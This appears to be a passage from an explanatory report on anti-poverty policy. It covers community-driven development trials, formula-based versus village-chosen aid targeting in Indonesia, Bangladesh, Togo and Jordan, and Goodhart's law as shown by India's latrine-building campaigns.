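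Another possibility is that the votes led to side deals. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to win a project for Hamlet Five, whose support he needed for re-election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to back the project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them. If many leaders did this, voters may have gained things that a list of projects wouldn't show. People in villages that voted were 34 points more likely to say someone had tried to win their support. But only two respondents in the survey said anyone had offered them something in return, and Olken thinks taking part is the more likely explanation.

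The study was also fairly small, with 49 villages, so Olken could have missed modest changes in project choice. It was short too, and he warned that satisfaction might fade if projects stayed the same. Satisfaction did fade in an Afghan study, where people in villages that voted thought better of the local economy and government midway through but not at the end.

Voting changed the women's proposals more than the general ones. It moved them towards poorer hamlets, but also towards the kinds of project that village leaders preferred, such as roads. Olken suggests that leaders had more influence over the list of options in poorer hamlets. Nearly everyone he interviewed would rather have a second-best project nearby than their favourite kind in another hamlet. The vote gave poor women more power to choose between the options, but not to decide what they were, so they may have chosen a nearby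 road over a water supply in another hamlet.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Labonne and Chase then compared what Philippine households had said they wanted with the projects their villages later proposed and won. The projects reflected local preferences, and matched the wishes of richer or better-educated households no more closely than those of others. But Casey notes that richer and poorer households had wanted much the same things to begin with. The projects could therefore have matched poorer households' wishes even if the rich had chosen them, so the result is weak evidence against capture.

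Men and women in Olken's Indonesian villages wanted different things. About 64% of men most wanted a road or bridge, compared with 38% of women, while 23% of women and only 3% of men most wanted clean water. The general proposals resembled what men wanted, and the women's proposals resembled what women wanted. This suggests that men tend to get their way when everyone decides together, although men may have felt freer to claim the general proposal because women had one of their own.

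Quotas for women on the committee seem to do less than a separate decision. In Congo, Tuungane required randomly chosen villages to have equal numbers of men and women on the committee. The rule raised women's share of seats from 31% to 47%, but it didn't change which projects villages chose or attitudes towards women. Women may have wanted the same projects as men, or they may have had seats without influence. When researchers later called meetings about a new $1,000 grant, men made 71% of the public comments, which fits the second explanation. Many of the women at these meetings said little, like the Bhil women at the Kribhco appraisals.

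Quotas have had larger effects in India, where the law reserves some elected positions on village councils for women, who then control substantial public money. The Afghan programme, which also required equal numbers of men and women, had effects somewhere in between. Researchers measured 82 outcomes for women there. About a third improved, including girls' school attendance, but the average effect was only 3% of a standard deviation.

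Villagers generally took part in decisions the way a programme's grant required, but seldom continued once the programme had ended. Communities in Congo that had been through Tuungane managed the $1,000 grant no more openly or democratically than others, and in Sierra Leone GoBifo had no effect on who spoke when villages chose between salt and batteries. An evaluator in Indonesia wrote that people followed the new procedures but did "not embrace the principles behind them". Liberia was a partial exception. When researchers there gave people money that they could keep or put towards a village project, men in villages that had been through a programme gave more than men elsewhere, while women gave generously in both.

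### What the villages gained

Casey combined the four experiments with comparable data on both public goods, such as wells and latrines, and economic welfare, such as household assets and market activity. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much villages or households normally differ. Standard errors, in brackets, show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Country | Public goods | Economic welfare |
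|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.123 (0.029) | 0.015 (0.017) |
| DR Congo | 0.013 (0.085) | −0.090 (0.060) |
| Liberia | −0.027 (0.058) | 0.089 (0.032) |
| Sierra Leone | 0.204 (0.039) | 0.376 (0.047) |
| All four combined | 0.120 (0.021) | 0.055 (0.014) |

An effect of 0.120 would move a village from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile, and 0.055 would move it to about the 52nd. These are small improvements, but the grants were small too.

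The combined welfare figure is less reliable than its standard error suggests. Casey weighted each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise studies count for more. Afghanistan gets about two thirds of the weight for economic welfare, but most of the combined effect comes from the very large estimate for Sierra Leone. Without Sierra Leone, the figure falls from 0.055 to about 0.024, which is not clearly different from zero. The public goods figure falls by a smaller share, from 0.120 to about 0.086.

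The gains in Sierra Leone lasted. Casey and colleagues returned to all 236 villages in 2016, nearly 12 years after the programme began, and found that the effect on public goods was about as large as before. GoBifo villages were nearly three times as likely to have a working grain store, which only 12% of the other villages had. The effect on economic welfare had fallen from 0.38 to 0.24. In Congo, by contrast, a follow-up found better school and clinic buildings but no improvement in health, education or income.

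Later evidence is less encouraging. Hatlebakk describes a World Bank project in eastern Congo that ran from 2016 to 2020 and offered $100,000 per community, far more than GoBifo had. Researchers randomly assigned it to about two thirds of 400 communities. They found no improvement in access to infrastructure, though they worried that their questionnaire had missed some of the many kinds of project. They also found less community organisation and more violence between social groups. In 2018 Casey had found no trial in which such a programme increased conflict within communities. Hatlebakk suspects that the large sums made people compete harder. This is plausible, but one trial can't show that the size of the grant caused the increase in violence.

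Hatlebakk also reports on a programme in Gambia that randomly selected 500 of 900 eligible villages for grants of about $10,000 each. Many villages spent the money on tractors, milling machines and draught animals, which are most useful to people with a lot of land. When researchers surveyed 56 villages in 2014, those with the programme had about a sixth fewer exchanges between households than those without it, and the drop appeared largest among marginalised groups. Economic gains were modest and uneven, in a pattern that suggested elite capture, which can happen without theft when large landowners benefit most from what a village buys.

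Nearly all these trials compared villages that had a programme with villages that didn't. They show that villagers can turn a small grant into useful buildings, but not that villagers choose better projects than officials would with the same money. Casey knew of no experiment that had compared villagers' choices with officials' choices, and considered running one a priority.

### The price of taking part

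Casey also argues that participation is a kind of tax. Villagers spend time choosing, planning and overseeing projects, and often contribute labour or money, while salaried officials in the capital get roads without having to attend meetings. Quotas that require the poorest people to attend make the tax regressive, since they can least afford to lose a day's work.

Tired people may also make worse decisions. When researchers in Indonesia asked communities to rank their households by poverty, the rankings became less accurate as each meeting went on.

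Some forms of participation take much less time than others. Olken estimated that a villager spent three hours at a meeting or ten minutes voting. At those rates, a meeting of 48 people took 144 hours of villagers' time, and a vote by 807 people took about 135. The vote gave about 17 times as many people a say in roughly the same total time, although these figures leave out the work of organising the vote and the hamlet meetings that drew up the options.

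Some participation probably protects the money and makes the project more useful, and GoBifo, which required a lot from villagers, also had the best results. But GoBifo differed from the other programmes in many ways, so we can't tell from its success how many of the meetings were necessary. Casey called for trials that vary the amount of facilitation within a single programme, which could show whether a village needs six months of a facilitator's time or would do as well with six weeks and a larger grant.

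## Can a formula find the people who need help?

A cash programme has to decide who gets the money, because almost everyone would like it and there isn't enough for everyone. Governments in richer countries often use a means test, which gives a benefit only to people with incomes below some limit. In poorer countries, most people who might qualify work on small farms or in informal jobs and have no record of what they earn. Many governments there instead use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as its roof, livestock and family size.

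Officials who use a formula don't have to ask poor people what they want. But villagers have their own views about who should get help first, and researchers in Indonesia have compared their choices with a formula's results.

### From a survey to a score

Statisticians start with a detailed survey of a few thousand households. They add up what each household spends and the value of any food it grows and eats, and call the total its consumption. The survey also records traits that an interviewer could check in a short visit. A regression then estimates how much higher or lower consumption tends to be in households with each trait:

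log(consumption per person) = a + b₁ × (brick walls) + b₂ × (motorbike) + b₃ × (family size) + … + error

Next, interviewers visit every household that might qualify, but record only the traits. The formula predicts each household's consumption from those traits. This prediction is the household's score, and households that score below a cutoff get the aid.

Suppose a simplified formula predicts daily consumption per person in dollars. It starts at $2.00, adds $0.80 for brick walls and $0.70 for a motorbike, and subtracts $0.10 for each household member. The poverty line and the cutoff are both $2.00.

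| Household | Brick walls | Motorbike | People | Score | Actual consumption | Gets aid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer | No | No | 5 | $1.50 | $1.40 | Yes, correctly |
| Trader | No | No | 4 | $1.60 | $3.10 | Yes (inclusion error) |
| Widow | Yes | No | 3 | $2.50 | $1.30 | No (exclusion error) |
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | 4 | $3.10 | $3.40 | No, correctly |

The trader does good business but rents a wooden house. The widow still lives in the brick house her husband built, though the family lost his income when he died. No cutoff gets both right, because the widow's score is higher than the trader's. A cutoff of $1.55 would exclude the trader but also the widow, and a cutoff of $2.60 would include the widow but also the trader.

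### How many poor people formulas miss

In *A poor means test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle tested such formulas on data from nine African countries. In a summary for the IMF (2017), they write that in most cases a formula could at least halve the rate at which a programme included people who weren't poor. But it also excluded many of the poor.

Part of the reason is that a regression predicts the average consumption of households with the same traits. The poorest households usually consume less than others that look like them, so the regression overestimates their consumption. If the cutoff is a fixed poverty line, many of these households score above it. Brown and colleagues found that statistical methods focused on the poor generally did better than the standard regression.

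Gazeaud's *A very poor means test?* reports that they also found that, on average, formulas reduced poverty only slightly more than giving everyone the same amount. Gazeaud asks whether even this result is too favourable, because such studies assume that surveys measure consumption accurately. Suppose large families forget to mention more of their purchases than small families do. The formula will then score large families as poorer than they are, and a test that uses the same survey will count those scores as correct.

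### Formulas and village meetings in Indonesia

Indonesia's government had good reason to look for better methods. In 2005–06 it chose recipients for a large cash programme by asking neighbourhood leaders for names and then applying a formula. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor, and that 47% of poor households got nothing. People protested about the lists, and over 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

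*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial that followed in 2008–09. The researchers worked with the government in 640 neighbourhoods, each in a different village and with an average of 54 households. They randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three ways of choosing which households would receive a single payment of about $3, roughly a day's wage.

In about a third of the neighbourhoods, interviewers went door to door and recorded 49 traits of each household for a formula. In another third, residents met to rank the households by wealth. They used a card for each household, as in participatory appraisal, but placed the cards one at a time along a string from richest to poorest instead of sorting them into piles. The government had fixed the number of recipients in advance, but no one at the meeting knew the number. The remaining neighbourhoods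 used a hybrid method, in which a meeting ranked the households and interviewers then applied the formula to those ranked poorest.

Before testing the methods, the researchers measured consumption in a sample of households. They also asked people to rank their neighbours in private and to rate their own poverty. The table compares each method's results with these measures.

| | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
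|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Correlation with consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with people's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cost per village, excluding residents' time | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The formula matched consumption slightly better than the meetings did, but it still missed 52% of the poor. Its 3-point advantage was only weakly significant, and the meetings' extra mistakes mostly involved households near the cutoff. The meetings found the very poorest households at least as well as the formula did. In a simulation by Alatas and colleagues, a larger programme paying about $10 a month would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with meetings,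 a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The hybrid cost the most and had no clear advantage.

The difference in satisfaction was much larger. About 57% of neighbourhood heads thought the formula was an appropriate method, while 94% thought the meetings were. Residents also wanted fewer changes to the lists made at meetings. They were just as satisfied when only a few invited leaders had attended, so people didn't have to take part to prefer the local method. They may have liked the list better, or liked knowing that local people had made it.

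A $3 payment may be too small to make people lie or fall out with their neighbours, so *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) compared the pilot with two much larger efforts.

In 2010–11 the government expanded a programme worth almost $1,000 per household over six years. The programme was for roughly the poorest 6% of households, and only those with children or a pregnant woman. The government randomly assigned 200 villages to have recipients chosen by a formula and 100 to have them chosen at community meetings. This time the meetings started with the formula's list of the poorest households, which filled about three quarters of the places, and residents could add or remove names.

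The government then used community selection across rural Indonesia during the pandemic. It had last done a full survey for the formula in 2015, and it urgently needed to reach poor people whom existing programmes had missed or who had just lost their income. From April 2020, villages could spend part of their annual grant on cash for such households. A committee collected names in each neighbourhood and a public meeting reviewed the list, with no outside facilitators. By November, over 8 million households had received the money, about $150 each.

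In the pilot, a household that consumed twice as much as another had 59% lower odds of getting aid. The odds were 68% lower in the $1,000 programme and 38% lower in the pandemic programme. The pandemic figure is smaller partly because households already receiving government aid, including many of the poorest, couldn't join. When Sumarto and colleagues counted all government aid in rural areas together, the odds were 56% lower.

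A formula would still have been a little better at finding people with low consumption. In the $1,000 programme, the people whom communities chose consumed about 10% more than those a formula would have picked, and in the pandemic programme about 13% more. The pandemic comparison favours the formula, because the researchers simulated the formula with data from March 2020, whereas the government's own data were five years old by then.

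People in the $1,000 programme were again more satisfied with community selection, though they wanted to change as many names on its lists as on the formula's. Sumarto and colleagues have no data on satisfaction with the pandemic programme, so the results show that villages can direct money towards poorer people on a national scale, but not whether villagers were happier with how it was done.

### Did villagers make mistakes or have a different idea of poverty?

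Tiredness partly explains why the pilot's meetings didn't always choose the households that consumed least, as the error rate rose by 5 to 10 percentage points between the start and the second half of a meeting. Elite capture, in which local leaders steer aid to themselves or their relatives, doesn't explain it, since leaders' families were less likely to get money under meetings than under the formula.

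But villagers' rankings also differed from consumption in consistent ways. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked widows' households as poorer and large households as richer. Their view of large households was reasonable, because bigger families can share things like stoves. Villagers also ranked leaders' relatives as richer than their consumption implied, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad year. They didn't penalise families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol.

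These views seem to have been widely shared. The meetings' lists matched what people had said about their neighbours in private, and how poor each person felt. Holding meetings in the afternoon, when more women came, didn't change the results. Villagers also knew something about each other's consumption that the formula's traits didn't capture. Alatas and colleagues concluded that villagers mostly had a different idea of poverty, which gave more weight to how well a household can earn a living or cope with trouble.

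Illness fits this account less well than widowhood does. In private, people in the pilot ranked households with a serious illness as poorer than their consumption implied, but the lists made at the meetings showed no clear adjustment for illness. In both of the larger programmes, communities did give extra weight to recent illness.

Consumption is a proxy for how well people live. If villagers choose a widow for aid over a young couple who consume slightly less, an economist who measures only consumption will record an error, even though the couple may have much better prospects. An agency can still learn something from the choice about whom villagers think it should help.

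Whether villagers notice recent misfortune is less clear, though this is a common argument for asking them who needs help. A formula can't detect that a farmer broke his leg last month, but his neighbours might know. *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) tested this in Central Java and found little evidence that neighbours know about such recent misfortunes.

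For *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, Trachtman's team visited 300 families in 10 farming communities of 50 to 70 households. These were close communities, where people said they knew roughly 13 of 20 randomly chosen families very well. The team asked each participant whether three other families had recently suffered a setback, such as a poor harvest or a death. Participants said they didn't know in 43% of cases, and the answers they did give were no more accurate than random guessing.

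Participants also ranked 10 families separately by food spending, need for money and assets. They earned more if their rankings matched what the families had reported about themselves. They did worst on spending and need, the measures that change quickly. When the researchers asked them to rank families from poorest to richest, with small payments going to the poorest, their answers correlated at 0.89 with their own rankings by assets. They often cited land ownership to explain their choices.

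Some of this can be reconciled with the Indonesian trials. Everyone in a village knows who is a widow, and widowhood can last for years, so neighbours can take it into account without following each other's daily lives. The extra weight on recent illness is harder to explain. A meeting may need only one person who knows that a neighbour is ill, whereas Trachtman's team questioned people separately. Their ten communities were also similar to one another and all in one district. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that village meetings can reliably find people who have just fallen on hard times, which was one aim of the pandemic programme. Villages in that programme did favour households that depended on money from relatives elsewhere, but that may also have been common knowledge.

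Another way to find people in need is to let them come forward. In some villages of the $1,000 trial, households had to apply before the government assessed them. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Targeting the poor* that this approach reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to run.

### Estimating poverty from phone records

Visiting every household is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried predicting poverty from phone use. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a formula and with village meetings in southern Bangladesh. They worked with GiveDirectly, a charity whose programme there gave about $300 in cash to each of 22,000 households.

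The researchers surveyed 5,006 households about their consumption and asked permission to use their phone records. For those who agreed, phone companies turned five months of records into 1,578 statistics, such as how often people topped up their credit, how many others they were in contact with, and which phone masts they passed. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on three quarters of the households to estimate consumption from these statistics, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

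The model still has to be trained on a survey, but once it is, scoring another household costs almost nothing. With a formula, someone has to visit each household. A visit cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4.00 elsewhere.

Aiken and colleagues weighed accuracy against cost by simulating programmes with budgets of about $5 million in Bangladesh and Togo. They assumed that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. They expressed each method's benefit as a percentage of what the programme could achieve if it identified the poorest households perfectly and at no cost.

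| Method | Poorest households found, Bangladesh | Benefit, Bangladesh | Poorest households found, Togo | Benefit, Togo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 52% | 58.5% | 63% | 65.7% |
| Phone data | 32% | 45.1% | 50% | 68.1% |
| Village meeting | 26% | 38.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Random choice | 21% | 32.6% | 29% | 34.9% |

In Bangladesh the formula clearly did better. Using phone data would have saved enough to raise each payment from $229 to $236, but that wouldn't have made up for missing so many poor households. In Togo phone data did slightly better overall, although the formula was still more accurate. The programme there had to screen about twice as many households with the same budget, and phone data predicted consumption better than it did in Bangladesh.

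The Togo result could be wrong in either direction. Aiken and colleagues say that screening a household cost $4.00, but their total of $311,650 for the formula works out to $1.25 per household. At $4.00, payments under the formula would fall from $78 to about $69, and phone data would outperform it by more. But the Togo data left out households without a phone number that the researchers could match to records, which makes phone data look better than it would be in practice. Giving the money to people in the poorest cantons (small administrative areas) would have achieved 61.8% of the possible benefit without phone records.

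Phone data makes most sense when a programme has little money for each household it screens. If a formula costs $4.00 per household, phone data does better when the budget per household is below about $15 according to the Bangladesh results, or about $51 according to the Togo results. Of the 95 countries whose budgets Aiken and colleagues examined, 66 spent more than $51 per household, so a formula would be the better choice for them, and only 10 spent less than $15. Governments can also spread the cost of a formula by using the same data for several years, but the formula's accuracy falls by an average of 9 percentage points a year.

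The village meetings in Bangladesh identified hardly more of the poorest households than random selection would have. They favoured widows and widowers, as in Indonesia, but a different idea of poverty doesn't seem to explain the weak result, because the meetings' rankings matched people's own sense of how poor they were only slightly better than they matched consumption. Private ratings from neighbours predicted consumption better than the meetings did, and people's ratings of themselves did better still. But nobody's payment depended on those ratings, and people would have a reason to exaggerate if it did.

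Residents were still 27 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with how the meetings had chosen people than with the phone method, and 35 points more likely to call the meeting process fair. This comparison is weak because the researchers had explained very little about the phone method and hadn't randomly assigned the two methods, and because the payments differed in size and timing. In an experiment in Niger, people were more likely to see the choice of recipients as legitimate when a formula had made it, so agencies can't assume that people everywhere will prefer a meeting.

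### Cheating and secret formulas

If people know how a formula works, they can try to lower their scores to qualify for aid. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found signs of this in Colombia, where households needed a poverty score below a cutoff to join social programmes. After local officials received the formula, unusually many households began to score just below the cutoff. The pattern was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were helping voters to qualify. Alatas and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether this would happen if each village had a fixed number of places. Cheating would then take aid from a neighbour, who would have a reason to object.

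Ordinary households may do less to change their scores. In an Indonesian experiment that Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues published in 2020, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. People there reported owning fewer televisions for a while, but television sales didn't fall. People can also change how they use their phones, but the studies in Bangladesh and Togo didn't test whether they would do so once money depended on their phone use.

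Jordan's government keeps its formula secret. Its Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps to finance, paid 120,000 households in 2022. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, first checks whether applicants meet basic rules, such as living below the official poverty line. It doesn't have enough money for all who meet them, so it ranks those applicants using 57 indicators. It refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing".

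Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes an applicant, Abdelhameed, who earned 250 dinars ($353) a month at a coffee shop in Amman. His rent and other expenses came to 460 dinars, and relatives abroad sometimes helped him. He found that he could submit the application only by lowering the expenses he reported to match his income. The agency said that applicants may list expenses up to about 20% above their income, and that it had set the limit because many people had reported high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed's actual expenses were too high to report under that rule as well.

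Others lost points for things they needed. Mariam's family, in one of the poorest villages in the south, used a car to fetch water but sometimes couldn't afford fuel. They received payments in 2021 but not in 2022, and she blamed the car. The agency replied that a car less than five years old rules a family out, but an older one only lowers its chances. The formula also counts only Jordanian citizens as household members. Unlike Jordanian men, Jordanian women can't pass their citizenship to their children, so a woman with a foreign husband may get less money or none.

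Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, 36 of whom had applied for Takaful themselves or as part of a family. Their accounts show how the rules can go wrong, but not how often. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most cost-effective programmes for reducing poverty, and that could be true even if every complaint is justified. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace Takaful with benefits for all children, disabled people and old people. One consultancy estimated that a modest version of these benefits would cost less than 1% of national income in its first year.

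Takaful was still running in early 2024, according to CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University. The centre also listed similar World Bank-funded programmes in other countries, including Morocco, Iraq, Egypt and Lebanon.

Human Rights Watch also asked Jordan to publish the formula's weights, its error rates and an evaluation from 2023. The Colombian case is a reason to be cautious about publishing the weights, although applicants can't easily challenge a score without them. Publishing the error rates would show how many poor families the formula misses, and wouldn't help anyone cheat.

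## What happens when a programme is judged by what is easy to count?

Governments that choose recipients by formula also use proxies to judge whether their programmes work. A health ministry may want fewer children to get diarrhoea, but measuring that across thousands of villages is slow and expensive, so it counts latrines, which is easier.

Judging a sanitation programme by its number of latrines may work well at first. Families who pay for their own latrine will mostly use it, so a district with more latrines will have less open defecation. But suppose the ministry starts promoting officials according to how many latrines they build. The cheapest way to raise the number is to dig small pits wherever digging is easy, and an official who spends an afternoon persuading a grandfather to stop going to the fields gets no credit for it. The count rises, but it becomes a worse guide to how many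 people use a latrine.

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in the data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This idea, now called Goodhart's law, is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People now apply it to many things, including the user ratings that developers train AI models to raise.

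Aid agencies are especially prone to judging programmes by what is easy to count. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that managers can't easily see what distant field staff do, so they set targets and ask for reports. Agencies that fear for their budgets do this most, because they need figures to show politicians. USAID, then the main American aid agency, had about 200 standard indicators, down from 500. Honig borrows a phrase from the management scholar Steven Kerr, "the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B".

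### Latrines built and latrines used

In 2011 about 67% of rural Indian households defecated in the open, even though the government had been paying for latrines for decades. Open defecation spreads germs that harm everyone nearby, including people who use latrines. Only 3% of people in Bangladesh, a poorer country, defecated in the open in 2012, so poverty alone doesn't explain the high rate in rural India.

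Coffey, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 3,235 households in five north Indian states for *Revealed Preference for Open Defecation* (2014). Most surveys asked only whether a household had a latrine, but Coffey's team asked where each person over the age of two usually defecated, which gave them data on 22,787 people. In 44% of households with a working latrine, at least one person still defecated in the open. Among people whose household owned a latrine, 21% defecated in the open (25% of males and 17% of females).

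Use depended heavily on who had built the latrine. In the table, the last column is a subset of the middle one.

| | No government help | Some government help | Built entirely by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households where someone defecates in the open | 36% | 54% | 67% |
| People who defecate in the open | 16% | 37% | 54% |
| Latrines that nobody in the household uses | 4% | 21% | 34% |
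| Median pit size (cubic feet) | 240 | 83 | 42 |

This is close to what Goodhart's law predicts. When a family builds its own latrine, owning one is a fairly good sign that they use it, because they wanted it enough to pay for it. That reason no longer applies if an official builds the latrine to raise the count.

Part of the difference must come from which families build their own latrines, since they may be richer or know more about disease. But Coffey and colleagues found that people at almost every level of wealth were more likely to use a latrine if the government hadn't helped to build it. The latrines themselves also differed, as the pit sizes show.

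The team then estimated what would happen in the four poorer states if the government built a latrine for every household that lacked one. Open defecation in the sample would fall from 70% of people to 51%. The true figure would probably be higher, because the model assumes that people without a latrine are as willing to use one as similar people who already have one, and because the sample included too many latrine owners. A fall of nearly 20 percentage points would still be a big improvement, but an official who counted latrines would report that the problem was solved.

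### What villagers thought a latrine should be

Over 78% of people without a latrine said cost was an important reason they defecated in the open. A surveyor who stopped there would probably have recommended that the government build cheap latrines for everyone.

Coffey's team also asked men to describe an inexpensive but usable latrine and to price its parts. The average was more than 21,000 rupees. The government allowed 10,000 rupees per latrine, and the simple kind common in Bangladesh cost about 2,500 after adjusting for local prices. When researchers asked people in rural Indonesia about a cheap latrine, the average answer was about 4,500 rupees with the same adjustment.

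Much of the gap seems to come from worry about having to empty the latrine pit. *Culture and the health transition* (Coffey, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) draws on the survey and on 100 in-depth interviews by the same team, in which people described this worry. Ideas about caste and purity make the job especially unwelcome in India. A very large pit can last a family a generation, but a small one fills up sooner, so some families with a government latrine may have avoided using it.

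The government shouldn't necessarily have built the latrines people described. A million rupees would pay for 100 latrines at the government's price, or about 48 at the villagers' price. If people used them at the rates in the table, and each household had seven members, the cheap latrines would serve about 320 people and the expensive ones about 280. That comparison probably overstates how much the expensive ones would be used, since families who build their own are keener to begin with. The interviews gave the government a more useful problem to work on, which was how to make a small pit acceptable or find someone willing to empty it.

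It also mattered whom the government asked. Young women and very old people were the most likely to use a latrine, but they rarely controlled the household's money. An interviewer who spoke only to the head of the household could have missed the people who wanted a latrine most.

Questions about beliefs were less helpful. According to r.i.c.e., the research institute where several of the team worked, 51% of people who defecated in the open thought it was at least as good for child health as using latrines. *Beyond toilets* (2026), a Governance Now column by Shivendra Pratap Singh, cites other studies in rural north India in which most people called open defecation bad, harmful or shameful but still did it. An agency could have used the first result to justify a health campaign and the second to argue that one would be pointless.

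### More latrines without healthier children

Latrines might still be worth counting if villages that got more of them became healthier. *The effect of improved rural sanitation on diarrhoea and helminth infection* (Clasen, Boisson and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial to test this in Odisha, in eastern India. The researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to a sanitation campaign led by WaterAid India and another 50 to wait. They tracked diarrhoea, intestinal worms and children's growth. *Promoting latrine construction and use in rural villages practicing open defecation*, an evaluation of how the campaign went, reports a follow-up period of 21 months.

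Latrine coverage rose, but the expected health gains didn't appear. In *Assessing longer-term effectiveness of a combined household-level piped water and sanitation intervention*, Reese, Routray and colleagues (2019) write that the wider Indian evidence also shows higher toilet coverage but limited immediate effects on health.

One reason may be that the campaign hardly changed how families disposed of young children's faeces. *The impact of a rural sanitation programme on safe disposal* (Freeman, Majorin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 1.1% of households in the Odisha trial put the faeces in a toilet or buried them before the campaign, which raised the share to 10.4%. But children could also have caught diarrhoea from dirty water or from neighbours without latrines. The trial is strong evidence that coverage was a poor proxy for health, but weaker evidence about the reason.

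### After 100 million toilets

In 2014 the Indian government began a much larger campaign, the Swachh Bharat ("Clean India") Mission. It built more than 102 million rural toilets in five years and declared rural India free of open defecation in 2019. The total had passed 122 million by September 2026, according to IANS's *Number of village household toilets cross 12.22 crore in Swachh Bharat drive* (2026).

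*Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India* (Kapur, Srivastav and colleagues, 2019) reports on a return visit in late 2018 to households from the 2014 survey. Many more of them had a latrine, but open defecation was still very common in all four states visited. These states had some of the worst rates in the country, so the result doesn't show how common the practice was elsewhere. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a declaration only a year later that open defecation had ended.

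There is surprisingly little recent national evidence on toilet use. India's family health survey for 2015–16 put open defecation at 54% of rural households, down from 75% a decade earlier. But it asked a single question about the whole household, which can miss a father or son who still defecates in the open. The first fact sheets from the latest round, released on 29 May 2026 (Chatterjee, *India's Child Health*, 2026), leave out sanitation. Officials quoted in The Pioneer's *NFHS-6 indicators not omitted* (2026) said that other surveys and databases already track sanitation coverage, and that a fuller report will follow. But even complete coverage figures won't show how many people use the toilets unless someone asks about each person.

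### Pupils in school and water in wells

School enrolment has the same weakness, because a child who learns nothing in a crowded classroom counts as much as one who learns to read. Nearly half of Indian women have now completed at least ten years of school, but *Development in transition* (Goyal and Acharya, 2026) points out that the family health survey contains little information about the quality of that schooling.

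An agency that looks only at enrolment also can't tell which school reforms work. In Kenya, according to Casey, researchers trained parents on school committees to hire and monitor contract teachers, and pupils learned more. In India, a programme that gave communities information and tools for testing children had no effect on learning. Test scores can show the difference between these programmes, but the psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that scores lose their value as a measure once they become the goal of teaching.

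A count of working wells depends heavily on when it is done. Between 1982 and 1991, a Finnish-funded programme dug wells in western Kenya and left village committees to maintain them. Miguel and Gugerty (2004), in *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, surveyed nearly 700 of these wells in 2000–01 and found that 57% had a normal flow of water. Casey describes this as nearly half of the wells failing within ten years, but some were almost twenty years old when surveyed, and Miguel and Gugerty didn't know when each was built. They also counted wells with a very low flow as failures.

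They do not blame targets either. The committees had no real power to make people pay for repairs, and many residents thought the water should be free. The wells are therefore a poor example of staff chasing a number, but they do show how misleading an early count can be, since the programme's record would have looked excellent on the day it finished.

### Letting field staff decide

If numbers mislead so easily, agencies could rely more on the judgement of staff who know the place. Honig tested this with data on more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies ran in 140 countries. He converted each project's success rating to a six-point scale and scored the agencies on how free they were from political control and how readily they delegated. He then compared each agency's results in stable and unstable countries.

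All the agencies did worse in unstable countries, but ratings fell much less for those with more freedom. The model predicts that ratings for an agency with the least freedom would be over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, compared with about 0.06 points lower for an agency with the most. Honig argues that this is because plans go out of date faster in unstable places, and staff who must meet a fixed target can't change course.

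In South Africa, USAID and DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, each ran a project to help town governments manage their money and services. USAID sent trainers to run sessions and counted how many people came, or "bums on seats", as one person involved put it. People on the project could tell that the training wasn't working, but they had targets to meet. DFID placed advisers in town offices for two or three years and let the advisers set the goals they reported on. Honig judged that DFID's project did better, though it wasn't a great success either.

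The statistical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers only nine agencies and nobody assigned their autonomy at random. *Choices, choices*, an IGC review of Honig's book, asks whether agencies should give staff more autonomy or simply choose them better. If the freer agencies also hired better people, Honig's results would overstate the effect of autonomy. The ratings also came from the agencies themselves or from evaluators they hired. Honig compared each agency only with itself, so one agency's generous ratings wouldn't distort the results, but he also can't say which agencies were best overall.

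Defenders of targets reply, reasonably, that numbers protect recipients from the people who are supposed to help them. A field officer who is free to use his own judgment can spend his time in the friendliest villages, or favour his own relatives or ethnic group. If the agency has to report how many latrines each hamlet received, people in a neglected hamlet can at least use the figures to support a complaint. Honig accepts much of this, and says that discretion leaves more room for prejudice, capture and honest mistakes. His data can't show how often these happen, because a project can earn a high overall rating while its staff ignore some of the people it was meant for.

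Agencies can also check on staff without giving them a target. In Olken's Indonesian road experiment, government audits reduced missing money, but getting more villagers to attend meetings didn't. An auditor can find out where the money went and leave staff free to decide how to run the project.

### When a target is safe to use

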